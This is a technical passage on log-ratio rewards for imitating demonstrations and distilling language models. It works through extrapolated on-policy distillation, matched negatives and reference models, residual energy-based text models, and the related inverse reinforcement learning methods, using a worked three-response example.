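Since the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the trainer can reward each token a that follows a prefix s with

r(s, a) = log pD(a|s) − log π0(a|s),

where the prefix includes the prompt. In the three-response example, suppose A starts with "Busy" while B and C start with "Sorry", and that C goes on to offer a new date.

| Choice | Base model | Demonstrators | Token log-ratio |
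|---|---|---|---|
| "Busy" at the start | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| "Sorry" at the start | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| A new date after "Sorry" | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.92 |
| No date after "Sorry" | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.69 |

The log-ratios along C add up to 1.61 and those along B to zero, as before.

In most reinforcement learning problems, a good choice now depends on what can happen later. The soft value V(s) measures this. It is the highest average of future rewards minus future penalties that any policy can obtain from prefix s. At β = 1 it satisfies

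V(s) = log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp[r(s, a) + V(s, a)],

where V(s, a) is the value of the prefix after adding token a. A finished response has a value of zero. Now go backward from the end. If every continuation of s has a value of zero, the sum is Σ_a π0(a|s) × pD(a|s)/π0(a|s) = Σ_a pD(a|s) = 1, and V(s) = log 1 = 0. So every prefix has a value of zero, all the way back to the prompt. After "Sorry", the sum is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, and at the start it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1.

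The optimal probability of a token is π0(a|s) exp[r(s, a) + V(s, a) − V(s)], which is pD(a|s) when the values are zero. The best policy therefore copies the demonstrators' next-token probabilities after every prefix, with no need for planning. Yang and colleagues note that on-policy distillation, in practice, counts only the next token's reward. This does not change the optimum, because the omitted value is zero. With unequal weights, the sums would no longer be one, and planning would matter.

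A classifier that scores only complete responses gives its whole reward at the end. The prefix "Sorry" then has a soft value of log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and "Busy" has −1.10, but the best policy is the same as with token log-ratios. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, for a setting with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. They show that every reward that makes a given policy optimal is the policy's scaled log-probability, plus the value of the current state, minus the expected discounted value of the next state, where the value can be any function of the state. Token log-ratios correspond to setting this function to zero. Rewarding the whole response at the end corresponds to setting it to the log-ratio of the prefix, and this end reward gives the trainer less information about which tokens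 contributed to it.

### Earlier versions in control research

Researchers working on games and robots used log-ratios this way before the idea reached language models. They usually call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour.

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, considered an agent that moves from state x to state y and pays a KL penalty for departing from baseline transition probabilities b(y|x). With β as the weight of the penalty, the optimal transition probabilities satisfy

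β log[π(y|x)/b(y|x)] = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x).

Here q(x) is the reward for being in state x, V is the soft value and γ discounts the future. If V were zero, as it is for token log-ratios, the scaled log-ratio would be the reward. In a game some positions are better than others, so Uchibe trained a logistic classifier with separate networks for q and V. The positive examples came from 1.5 million frames of people playing six Atari games. For the negatives, Uchibe took a random action from each state the players had visited, so both sets contained the same starting states. The resulting agents scored higher than behaviour cloning, and the estimated values sped up learning from the games' original rewards.

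*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2020) replaces the fixed baseline with the learner's latest policy. Its method, Entropy-Regularized Imitation Learning (ERIL), alternates between estimating the log-ratio of expert to learner and training the learner to reduce the reverse KL. ERIL uses two classifiers, one for states and one for transitions that include the action. Uchibe's earlier classifier is a special case. On six simulated movement tasks, ERIL outperformed all five imitation methods it was compared with, including behaviour cloning. It also needed considerably fewer interactions with the environment than generative adversarial imitation learning, an older method that trains a classifier against the learner.

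In a robot-arm task, ERIL's separate classifier for states was essential when the learner and the expert started from different positions. This mismatch doesn't arise with language models if the demonstrations and the base samples answer the same prompts.

The cancellation also happens with penalties other than KL. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su, et al., 2020) shows that for any strongly convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities, a matching reward can be computed from the expert's policy. Reinforcement learning with that reward and penalty minimizes a divergence from the learner to the expert. For a KL penalty to a base model, the matching reward is the log-ratio reward, and the divergence is the reverse KL.

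### Why robots need visit frequencies

Swamy and colleagues describe text generation as a tree-shaped decision process. Choosing a token only appends it to the prefix, so there is only one way to reach any prefix. The probability of reaching a prefix is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and a model with unrestricted token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses.

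A robot chooses its actions but not their consequences, and it can reach the same state by many routes. If it copies the expert's actions imperfectly, a small error can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a larger error. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn et al., 2026) cites these compounding errors as the reason recent methods match visit frequencies. The visit frequency d(s, a) is the discounted share of time an agent spends in state s taking action a, so it includes the later effects of each action.

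Visit frequencies must satisfy the Bellman flow constraint, which requires the visits to a state to equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from other states. *OLLIE* (2024) points out that recorded frequencies typically violate this constraint. If a robot's pushes moved a box in 7 of 10 recorded attempts when the true chance is one half, no policy can reproduce the record exactly. A policy can at best produce the closest frequencies that the environment allows.

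Kim et al. (2022), in *DemoDICE*, used log-ratios of visit frequencies to learn from fixed datasets, with a few expert demonstrations and additional imperfect ones. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, write the objective as

−KL(dπ||dE) − α KL(dπ||dU),

where dπ, dE and dU are the visit frequencies of the policy, the expert data and the imperfect data. Adding and subtracting log dU turns this into

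E_dπ[log(dE/dU)] − (1 + α) KL(dπ||dU).

In DemoDICE, the imperfect data take the place of the base model. At α = 0 the weights would be equal and dU would cancel, but DemoDICE uses a positive α, which keeps the policy closer to the imperfect data. *OLLIE* criticizes this as a bias in the imitation objective. Seo and colleagues avoid this bias in their method, which uses the unlabelled data only as a common reference for the ratios.

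Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, dealt with demonstrations that show states but not actions. Their method, SMODICE, rewards log[dE(s)/dO(s)], where dO describes the offline data, but its penalty compares states and actions together. Only the part of the penalty that concerns states cancels. The objective to minimize becomes

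KL(dπ(s)||dE(s)) + E_dπ[KL(π(a|s)||πO(a|s))],

where πO(a|s) gives the action probabilities in the offline data. The policy tries to visit the expert's states but still pays for choosing different actions from those in the data. Ma and colleagues assume that the offline data cover every state the expert visits, so that the ratio is defined. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* removes the coverage assumption by comparing mixtures of distributions while keeping the goal of imitating the expert.

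DemoDICE and SMODICE both finish with weighted behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the offline data with each example weighted. For text, with equal weights on the reward and the penalty, the weight of a base sample would be pD(y)/π0(y). Out of 100 base samples in the three-response example, the 60 copies of A would count as 20, the 30 copies of B as 30 and the 10 copies of C as 50. Training on these weighted samples is, on average, the same as supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

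## What happens when the reward and the penalty have different weights

The base model cancels out of the optimum only if the reward and the KL penalty have equal weights. For any β, putting the log-ratio reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(log[pD(y)/π0(y)]/β) = pD(y)^(1/β) π0(y)^(1 − 1/β).

If λ = 1/β is the weight of the reward when the penalty has weight 1, the optimal policy is proportional to pD^λ π0^(1−λ). Its logarithm is log π0 + λ(log pD − log π0), up to a normalizing constant. As λ increases from 0, this expression moves in a straight line from the base model's log-probabilities, reaches the demonstrators' at λ = 1, and continues past them.

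| β | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Near 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 2, for example, the weights are √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346, 0.3 and √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.224, and dividing by their sum gives the second row. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 interpolate from the base model to the demonstrators, and policies with λ above 1 extrapolate past the demonstrators in the same direction. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the largest ratio pD/π0, which here is C.

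### What extrapolation favours

The response with the largest ratio may be one that the demonstrators rarely give. Suppose the demonstrators give a fourth response once in a thousand times and the base model gives it once in ten thousand. Its ratio is 10, twice that of C. At β = 0.5 it gets only 0.3% of the probability, but at β = 0.1 it gets about half.

When λ is above 1, the exponent on π0 is negative, so if the demonstrators give two responses equally often, the optimal policy favors the one that is rarer under the base model. If that response is ten times rarer, the optimal policy gives it 10^(λ−1) times as often as the other. That is about 1.8 times at λ = 1.25 and 10 times at λ = 2.

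Whether this helps depends on why the base model rarely gives the response, because extrapolation exaggerates every difference between the demonstrators and the base model, including the ones that make the demonstrators worse. The arithmetic mistake appears in 5% of demonstrations. If the base model makes it 20% of the time, the optimal policy at λ = 2 makes it only 1.1% of the time, so extrapolation can produce a policy better than its demonstrators. But if the base model makes the mistake 1% of the time, the optimal policy at the same λ makes it 22% of the time.

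Raising λ also magnifies errors in the estimated ratio, because an error of e(y) becomes λe(y). At λ = 1, overrating a bad response by 5 raised its probability from 0.1% to 13%. If the base model already matches the demonstrators on that prompt, the same error raises the probability to 34% at λ = 1.25 and 96% at λ = 2.

*DreOPD* (Lin, Cai et al., 2026) gives a condition under which extrapolation is guaranteed to help. The demonstrators are replaced with a teacher model that is itself the optimum for some true reward r, with a KL penalty of weight β_T to the reference model. The log-ratio of teacher to reference is then r/β_T plus a constant, and the extrapolated policy is proportional to π_ref exp(λr/β_T). The teacher's own training would have reached this policy with a penalty λ times smaller. The policy's average true reward never falls as λ rises, because its derivative with respect to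 λ is the variance of the reward divided by β_T.

Human demonstrators do not meet this condition, because they did not start as the base model and then optimize a reward. The ratio of pD to π0 therefore also reflects differences in vocabulary, length and formatting, and a λ above 1 exaggerates those differences too.

### Normalizing token by token

Applying the formula to each next token gives the same policy as applying it to whole responses only when λ = 1. The token-wise version gives token a after prefix s a probability proportional to pD(a|s)^λ π0(a|s)^(1−λ), normalized separately at each prefix.

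In the example where A starts with "Busy" and both B and C start with "Sorry", the weights at λ = 2 are 0.2²/0.6 = 0.067 for "Busy" and 0.8²/0.4 = 1.6 for "Sorry". After "Sorry", the weights are 0.625²/0.25 = 1.563 for a new date and 0.375²/0.75 = 0.188 for no date.

| Normalization at λ = 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.857 |
| Over whole responses | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.872 |

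The two weights after "Sorry" sum to 1.75. Normalizing over whole responses multiplies the weight of "Sorry" by this sum, raising it from 1.6 to 2.8, while "Busy" has only one continuation and keeps its weight. The logarithm of the sum, 0.56, is the soft value of the prefix "Sorry", which was zero when the reward and the penalty had equal weights. For λ above 1, the soft value is positive wherever the demonstrators and the base model differ in what follows. The whole-response optimum therefore gives extra weight to prefixes after which they differ a lot, an effect the token-wise policy does not include.

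A simpler case is raising a model's own probabilities to a power α to make it more decisive. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that doing this for whole responses differs from doing it for each token, which is low-temperature sampling. The whole-response version favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calculates the difference exactly from the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a measure of how spread out they are. At α = 2, if one token has a single possible continuation and another has four equally likely ones, the whole-response version favours the first token four times as strongly as the per-token version does.

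Computing the exact whole-response policy requires summing over every possible continuation, so people usually use the token-wise one instead. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses it to preview other values of β without retraining. At each step, the method adds λ times the logits of the trained model to (1 − λ) times those of its reference. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

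### On-policy distillation

Most experiments with λ above 1 come from on-policy distillation, where a student model trains on its own responses to match a teacher's probabilities. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training raises a token's probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

Having rewritten this as a log-ratio reward with an equally weighted KL penalty, Yang and colleagues gave the reward a weight of its own:

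λ E_π[log pT(y) − log π_ref(y)] − KL(π||π_ref),

where pT is the teacher. In training, the amount by which they reinforce a sampled token is, as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) writes it out,

log(pT/π) + (λ − 1) log(pT/π_ref),

with all three probabilities taken for that token after its prefix. The first term is ordinary distillation. The second is a bonus for tokens that the teacher gives more often than the reference model does, and Yang and colleagues call the method ExOPD when λ is above 1.

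Because this update counts only the next token's reward, it converges to the token-wise policy rather than the whole-response optimum that Yang and colleagues derive. The experiments do not show how much this difference matters at λ = 1.25.

Learning from a teacher whose probabilities are known is easier than learning from demonstrations alone. The trainer can compute the log-ratio exactly for every token, so there is no estimation error for λ to magnify and no need for a classifier, which could reward length or authorship instead of quality. If the teacher is the reference model after reinforcement learning, the log-ratio also measures little besides the effect of that training. The results below are therefore closer to an upper limit on what extrapolation could do with a reward learned from demonstrations.

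### The experiments of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a math teacher and a coding teacher from Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer or for code that passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. The original model then served as both the student and the reference model. The student trained on each teacher's signal for 50 steps, with λ from 0 to 1.5 in increments of 0.25.

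As λ increased from 0 to 1, accuracy and response length rose steadily from the original model's levels to the teacher's. At λ = 1.25, the student outperformed its teacher. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four math competitions and three coding benchmarks. It also includes the same comparison with teachers trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 (math) or 300 (code).

| | Math | Code | Math, longer-trained teacher | Code, longer-trained teacher |
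|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Standard distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

To check whether the first math teacher was undertrained, Yang and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score only to 46.9. But with 1,200 steps the teacher reached 51.9, well above the extrapolated student's 48.0. A new student extrapolated from this stronger teacher led it by only 0.3 points on math, compared with 2.0 for the first pair, while the student's lead on code did not shrink. On math, then, extrapolation seems to have given the first student some of what its teacher would have learned from more reinforcement learning, with less compute.

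Yang and colleagues trained these teachers without a KL penalty, so the teachers do not quite satisfy Lin and colleagues' condition. Each teacher's log-ratio to the original model shows which way training moved the teacher, but it is not an exact multiple of the reward.

At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then optimizes for the few tokens with extremely large log-ratios. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the released math configuration with a smaller student. Raising λ lowered accuracy when they cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, roughly the limit that Yang and colleagues used, but increased it when they allowed 32,000. Some of the accuracy loss at λ = 1.5 may therefore come from answers that were cut off at the length limit.

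### Which reference model to use

The reference model has no effect at λ = 1, but for any other λ it determines the bonus term. When the teacher is a trained version of the student, the natural reference is the student's starting point. When the teacher is a larger model, the reference could be either the small model the student starts from or the large model before its reinforcement learning. The log-ratio to the small model reflects both the teacher's training and every other difference between the large and small models.

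Yang and colleagues compared the two references using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 4-billion-parameter teachers. Using the teacher's earlier version gave better results on both math and code, but it requires access to that version and more computation. The simpler reference, the student's own starting point, also helped with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, where λ = 1.25 raised the math average from 23.1 to 25.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6 to 45.3 for a 4-billion-parameter student.

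Lin and colleagues, working on image generators, deliberately made the reference model worse, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision. This widens the gap between the reference and the teacher, which strengthens the extrapolation at a given λ. Their proof that this helps assumes the damage is exactly opposite to the reward. Lowering the precision doesn't necessarily satisfy this assumption, but their students still beat specialized teachers on most of the metrics they tested.

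### Amplified errors

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested whether extrapolation magnifies a teacher's mistakes. They fine-tuned a teacher to end a list one item too early in about a fifth of its outputs, then distilled it into students that already made this mistake occasionally. With λ = 1, the students ended up making the mistake about as often as the teacher. With λ = 1.4, a student that had made it in 1.3% of its outputs before distillation made it in nearly half afterward, and one that had started at 3.8% made it in more than a third.

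The formula for a two-way choice predicts 43% and 33%, so it describes these students fairly well. It also explains why the student that began with fewer mistakes ended with more. The starting student is the reference model, and extrapolation gives more weight to responses that are rarer under the reference.

Students that almost never made the mistake at the start learned it in only one run within 42 training steps, across all the values of λ tested, even though the target policy at λ = 1.4 makes the mistake most of the time. Training can reinforce a response only after the student samples it. This protection may not last, because some students did learn the mistake in longer runs at λ = 1.

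### Limiting or redirecting the extrapolation

Several later papers keep the bonus term but try to control where it applies. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves ordinary distillation unchanged and multiplies each token's bonus by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 where student and teacher give the sampled token the same probability, and falls quickly as the two probabilities diverge. A second factor, adjusted during training, keeps the effective λ between 1 and 2.

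With the same kind of student and teachers as Yang and colleagues used, REOPD scored 47.66% on math, compared with 47.47% for a fixed λ of 1.25 and 46.28% for standard distillation. Its lead over the fixed λ was 7 answers out of 3,840. On code, REOPD scored 63.45%, slightly below the 63.60% for the best fixed value, λ = 1.5. These results also repeat the earlier test of λ = 1.25. They confirm its gain on math, but on code it did worse than standard distillation, at 61.72% against 62.55%.

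The main advantage of REOPD is that it avoids a separate search for λ in each domain. The token weights seem to make this safe. By the end of math training, the average effective λ was 1.85, and without the weights accuracy fell to 43.39%. But the weights measure agreement between student and teacher, so they cannot detect a token on which both are wrong, as Sun and colleagues note.

*D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) limits how far the target can move from the teacher by capping the KL from target to teacher at each prefix. The paper shows that a fixed λ can fail badly even if the log-ratio is accurate on average. Suppose teacher and reference agree after some prefix, except on one token that the teacher produces one time in a million, and the log-ratio overrates that token by 13.8. The squared error averaged over the teacher's tokens is only 0.0002, yet at λ = 2 the target policy produces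 the token half the time. With a cap of 1 nat, the target could produce it at most 12% of the time.

The method also extrapolates away from both the teacher's earlier version and the initial student, and it trains with the forward KL so the student can learn tokens it rarely samples. Fang and colleagues tested it on three pairs of Qwen3 models, with one training run for each setting. The figures are average accuracy in percent on three math competitions.

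| Teacher and student | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | D2-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| 4B to 1.7B | 34.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| 30B to 8B | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |

Even with extrapolation, all these students remain far below their teachers. Extrapolation may simply have pushed the student harder in the right direction within a limited training time. For the first pair, accuracy dropped from 47.2 to 34.2 without extrapolation and to 43.3 without the cap. For the third pair, however, results improved from 43.2 to 48.5 as Fang and colleagues loosened the cap from 1 nat to 16, so it is hard to conclude that the cap helps in general. In the first pair, using the initial student alone as the reference worked slightly better than using the teacher's earlier version alone (45.1 versus 44.3), the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found.

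Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, extrapolate the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. For each token of a student's response, they compute the activations of the teacher and of the teacher's earlier version at every layer. They then train the student's activations toward the teacher's plus λ − 1 times the difference between the two. On four pairs of models, with λ = 1.25, the students scored on average 0.3 to 1.1 points above their teachers, though three of the four margins were within one standard deviation across training runs.

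In the same experiments, students trained by extrapolating output probabilities with λ = 1.25 scored below their teachers on all four pairs, and below the untrained student on three. In those three pairs, reinforcement learning had improved the teacher by only 3 to 6 points, compared with about 30 points for Yang and colleagues' math teacher, so there was much less useful difference to extrapolate.

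Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to sampling noise. The log-ratio of a single sampled token varies from sample to sample, and extrapolation adds a term to the variance that grows with (λ − 1)². This explanation fits λ = 2, where the variance was 12.6 times as large as at λ = 1. It fits λ = 1.25 less well. They report that the variance is lowest near λ = 1.14, and since it is quadratic in λ, it should stay below its λ = 1 level until about λ = 1.28. Training on activations avoids the sampling noise, but it requires a teacher and a student with the same architecture, and written demonstrations include no activations to extrapolate.

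## Rewards trained against a fine-tuned model's outputs

Trainers usually run supervised fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning, so by the time they need a reward they have a second model to sample from. If they take the negatives from the fine-tuned model πS instead of the base model, the same kind of classifier estimates

log pD(y|x) − log πS(y|x),

the residual reward. It measures what fine-tuning has not yet copied. In the three-response example it is log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 for A, 0 for B and log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for C, because the fine-tuned model still gives A too often and C too rarely.

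### Matching the negatives to the reference model

Let π_neg be the model that supplies the negatives and π_ref the reference model for the KL penalty. With base negatives, the optimum at β = 1 was proportional to pD(y) π_ref(y)/π0(y). With other negatives, π_neg takes the place of π0:

π*(y) ∝ pD(y) × π_ref(y)/π_neg(y).

When the two models are the same, the fraction is 1 and the optimum is pD. There are four ways to combine the base model and the fine-tuned model:

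| Negatives | Reference | A | B | C | Reverse KL to pD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The fine-tuned model has a reverse KL of only 0.03 before any reinforcement learning, so both mismatched combinations make it worse.

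With fine-tuned negatives and a base reference, the weights are 0.2 × 0.6/0.3 = 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.125 for C. The probability of C falls from 0.40 in the fine-tuned model to 0.15. The residual reward covers only the small difference between πS and pD, but the penalty covers the full difference from π0. If fine-tuning had been perfect, the residual reward would be log 1 = 0 for every response. With nothing to offset the penalty, the optimal policy would be the base model, so reinforcement learning would completely undo the fine-tuning.

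Using base samples as negatives and the fine-tuned model as the reference causes the opposite problem, because the step from π0 to πS counts twice, once in the reference model and again in the reward. After perfect fine-tuning, the optimum would be proportional to pD²/π0, which is the extrapolated policy for λ = 2 (0.02, 0.10 and 0.87). A trainer could easily do this by accident, by training a reward model on base samples and then using the fine-tuned model as the reference, as is usual.

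Either mismatch can be corrected exactly, because the trainer can compute both models' probabilities. Adding log π_neg(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) to each sampled response's reward cancels the unwanted fraction and makes pD the optimum again.

The two matched pairs have the same optimum at β = 1, but they differ in how hard the reward is to learn. The forward KL from the demonstrators is 0.585 to the base model and 0.03 to the fine-tuned model. For long responses, the KL to the base model could be far above 20 nats, so fine-tuned negatives may be the only ones close enough to the demonstrations for a classifier to measure the ratio. A matched fine-tuned pair is also less sensitive to β. At β = 0.5, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59, while the base pair gives C a probability of 0.87.

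The drawback is that there is less left to learn. With 100 demonstrations, the observed frequency of C is typically off by about 0.05, which is an eighth of the gap between the demonstrators and the base model but half the gap between the demonstrators and the fine-tuned model.

Reusing the fine-tuning data as the positive examples can completely hide the gap. An unrestricted model fine-tuned on the earlier dataset of one A, four B and five C reproduces those frequencies exactly, so a classifier trained to distinguish the same ten demonstrations from the model's samples finds no difference. The true residual rewards are log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for A, −0.29 for B and 0 for C, but estimating them requires new demonstrations.

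### A matched pair for generating text

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used a matched pair of this kind without any reinforcement learning. They trained an ordinary language model on news text and then trained a classifier to separate real continuations from the model's own. Their final model multiplies the two:

P(y) ∝ P_LM(y) exp(−E(y)),

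where the energy E is the negative of the classifier's logit. This is the formula for the optimal policy at β = 1, with the language model as both the source of negatives and the reference. As in noise-contrastive estimation, the optimum is the distribution of real text. A companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), motivates the construction by showing that classifiers could easily recognize text from the language models of the time.

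To generate text, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Each continuation was 40 tokens long and followed a 120-token passage.

They measured fit with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The table shows their results on held-out news text. The figures for the residual models are estimates.

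| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17.6 |
| Ordinary language model with twice the parameters | 15.7 |
| Residual model, classifier reads left to right | 15.6 |
| Residual model, classifier reads in both directions | 14.6 |
| The same with a larger classifier pretrained on other text | 14.0 |

A left-to-right classifier barely improved on a larger language model trained by maximum likelihood. The clear gain came from a classifier that processed the whole continuation in both directions, which a model that generates one token at a time cannot do. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof does not cover this case, because the classifier and the language model cannot express the same functions.

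Human raters preferred the residual model with the largest classifier to the original language model on 59% of passages. They showed no clear preference for the larger ordinary model, despite its lower perplexity.

Using 10,000 samples is reasonable because a small set would seldom include the continuations that should get the most weight. Over 40 tokens, a drop in perplexity from 17.6 to 14.0 means that a typical real continuation is about 9,000 times as likely under the residual model as under the language model.

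Deng and colleagues warn that the method would fail with a weak language model, because resampling can only select from continuations the model produces. The classifier would also learn less. The loss is symmetric in positives and negatives, so the classifier can reduce it by learning the simple flaws of the negatives instead of the structure of real text. It would then mainly remove the worst samples.

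### Negatives from the current policy

A residual reward becomes outdated as the policy moves away from πS. Some methods therefore keep retraining the classifier during reinforcement learning, with the policy's recent responses as negatives. The reward is then log pD − log π_t, where π_t is the current policy.

Without a KL penalty, this procedure trains the policy toward pD. For a very small update, the gradient of the average reward equals the gradient of −KL(π||pD), so each update lowers the reverse KL. Training stops when the policy reaches pD and every response has a reward of zero. Using a classifier's log D as the reward gives the same stopping point, because D is one half for every response when the policy matches pD. Retraining the classifier therefore removes the bias that log D has when the classifier is fixed.

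The updates have to be small, because each reward is valid only near the policy whose samples trained the classifier. If the policy started from the base model and fully optimized the first reward, it would always answer C. When the next classifier was trained, C would make up all of the negatives but only half of the demonstrations, so its reward would be log 0.5 = −0.69. A and B would appear only in the demonstrations, so their rewards would have no upper limit, and the policy would stop answering C.

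Adding a KL penalty to the base model moves the target away from pD. At the optimum, the reward and the penalty balance for every response, up to a constant:

log[pD(y)/π(y)] = β log[π(y)/π0(y)] + constant,

which gives π(y) ∝ pD(y)^(1/(1+β)) π0(y)^(β/(1+β)).

| β | Classifier trained once, on base samples (A, B, C) | Classifier retrained on the current policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.26 |
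| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.87 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.45 |

At β = 1, retraining leaves the policy halfway between the base model and the demonstrators in log-probability. The expected retrained reward is already the full negative reverse KL to pD, so nothing in it cancels the penalty's pull toward the base model. But a retrained classifier never moves the policy past the demonstrators, however small β is.

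Arenz and Neumann, in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, keep pD as the target by penalizing distance from the previous policy instead of a fixed model. Their method, NAIL, retrains the classifier on samples from π_t and then improves

E_π[log pD(y) − log π_t(y)] − KL(π||π_t) = −KL(π||pD).

For text, π_t cancels just as π0 did before. In every round, the negatives and the reference both come from the previous policy, so they match, and the policy can take large steps safely.

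Arenz and Neumann worked with robots, where the ratio compares visit frequencies and the cancellation leaves an extra term. That term is never negative, and leaving it out gives an upper bound on the reverse KL. The bound is exact at the previous policy, so any policy that lowers the bound also lowers the true reverse KL. They prove that repeating the procedure converges to a stationary point, assuming a perfect classifier in every round. They acknowledge that the procedure's advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which alternates classifier training with small policy updates, can be hard to show in practice.

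The NAIL analysis also explains why adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works. AIRL writes the classifier's logit as f(s, a) − log π(a|s), where f is learned and π is the policy whose samples serve as negatives. When AIRL updates the policy, it also updates π inside the logit, which has the same effect as NAIL's penalty. For text, f learns log pD, so it still represents the demonstrators' distribution after training ends, whereas the ordinary adversarial reward approaches a constant as the policy approaches that distribution.

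NAIL gives the penalty the same weight as the reward (β = 1). With another β, each round multiplies the remaining difference in log-probabilities between the policy and the demonstrators by 1 − 1/β, apart from normalization. At β = 2 the difference halves every round, so the policy still converges to pD, but more slowly. At β = 0.5 the factor is −1, and in the example the policy would alternate forever between the base model and the extrapolated policy that gives C 87% of the time. Below 0.5, each round overshoots by more than the last.

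Repeated rounds also help correct classifier errors. The rare bad response that a classifier overrated by 5 in an earlier example would make up 13% of the negatives in the next round, but still only 0.1% of the demonstrations. Its correct reward would be log(0.001/0.13) = −4.9, and a new classifier would have plenty of copies to learn this from. Each round requires new samples and more classifier training.

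### Three reward models from the same demonstrations

The rule for negatives and references assumes an exact ratio. In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar tested how useful learned ratios were in practice. They used GPT-4's answers to prompts from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 25,600 harmless responses and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 42,700 helpful ones. For each task, they then trained three reward models with different positives and negatives.

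| Positives | Negatives | Quantity estimated | Exact values in the example (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Base model | log pD/π0 | −1.10, 0, 1.61 |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model | log pD/πS | −0.41, 0, 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model | log πS/π0 | −0.69, 0, 1.39 |

Each reward model selected the best of N responses from the fine-tuned model, and public reward models scored the selections. The third reward model, which was trained without demonstrations, did best on both tasks and matched or beat a reward model trained on human preference labels.

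GPT-4 then compared the responses chosen by the winning reward model with two alternatives. The figures are percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without selection | 67.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 2.9 |
| Selection by the preference-trained reward model | 42.2 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 38.3 |

Sun and van der Schaar predicted this result, expecting classifiers trained on the demonstrations to learn mostly who wrote the text. The problem should be worse when the negatives come from the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning has already removed much of the difference in quality but not the difference in authorship. When both sets of text come from versions of the same small model, the classifier can't rely on authorship and has to use whatever fine-tuning changed.

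The harmlessness task gives another reason to expect a poor residual reward. The fine-tuned GPT-2 already scored higher on this task than GPT-4's demonstrations, possibly because GPT-4 refused or filtered some of the test prompts. A reward for outputs that resemble GPT-4's more than the fine-tuned model's would therefore tend to favor lower-scoring outputs.

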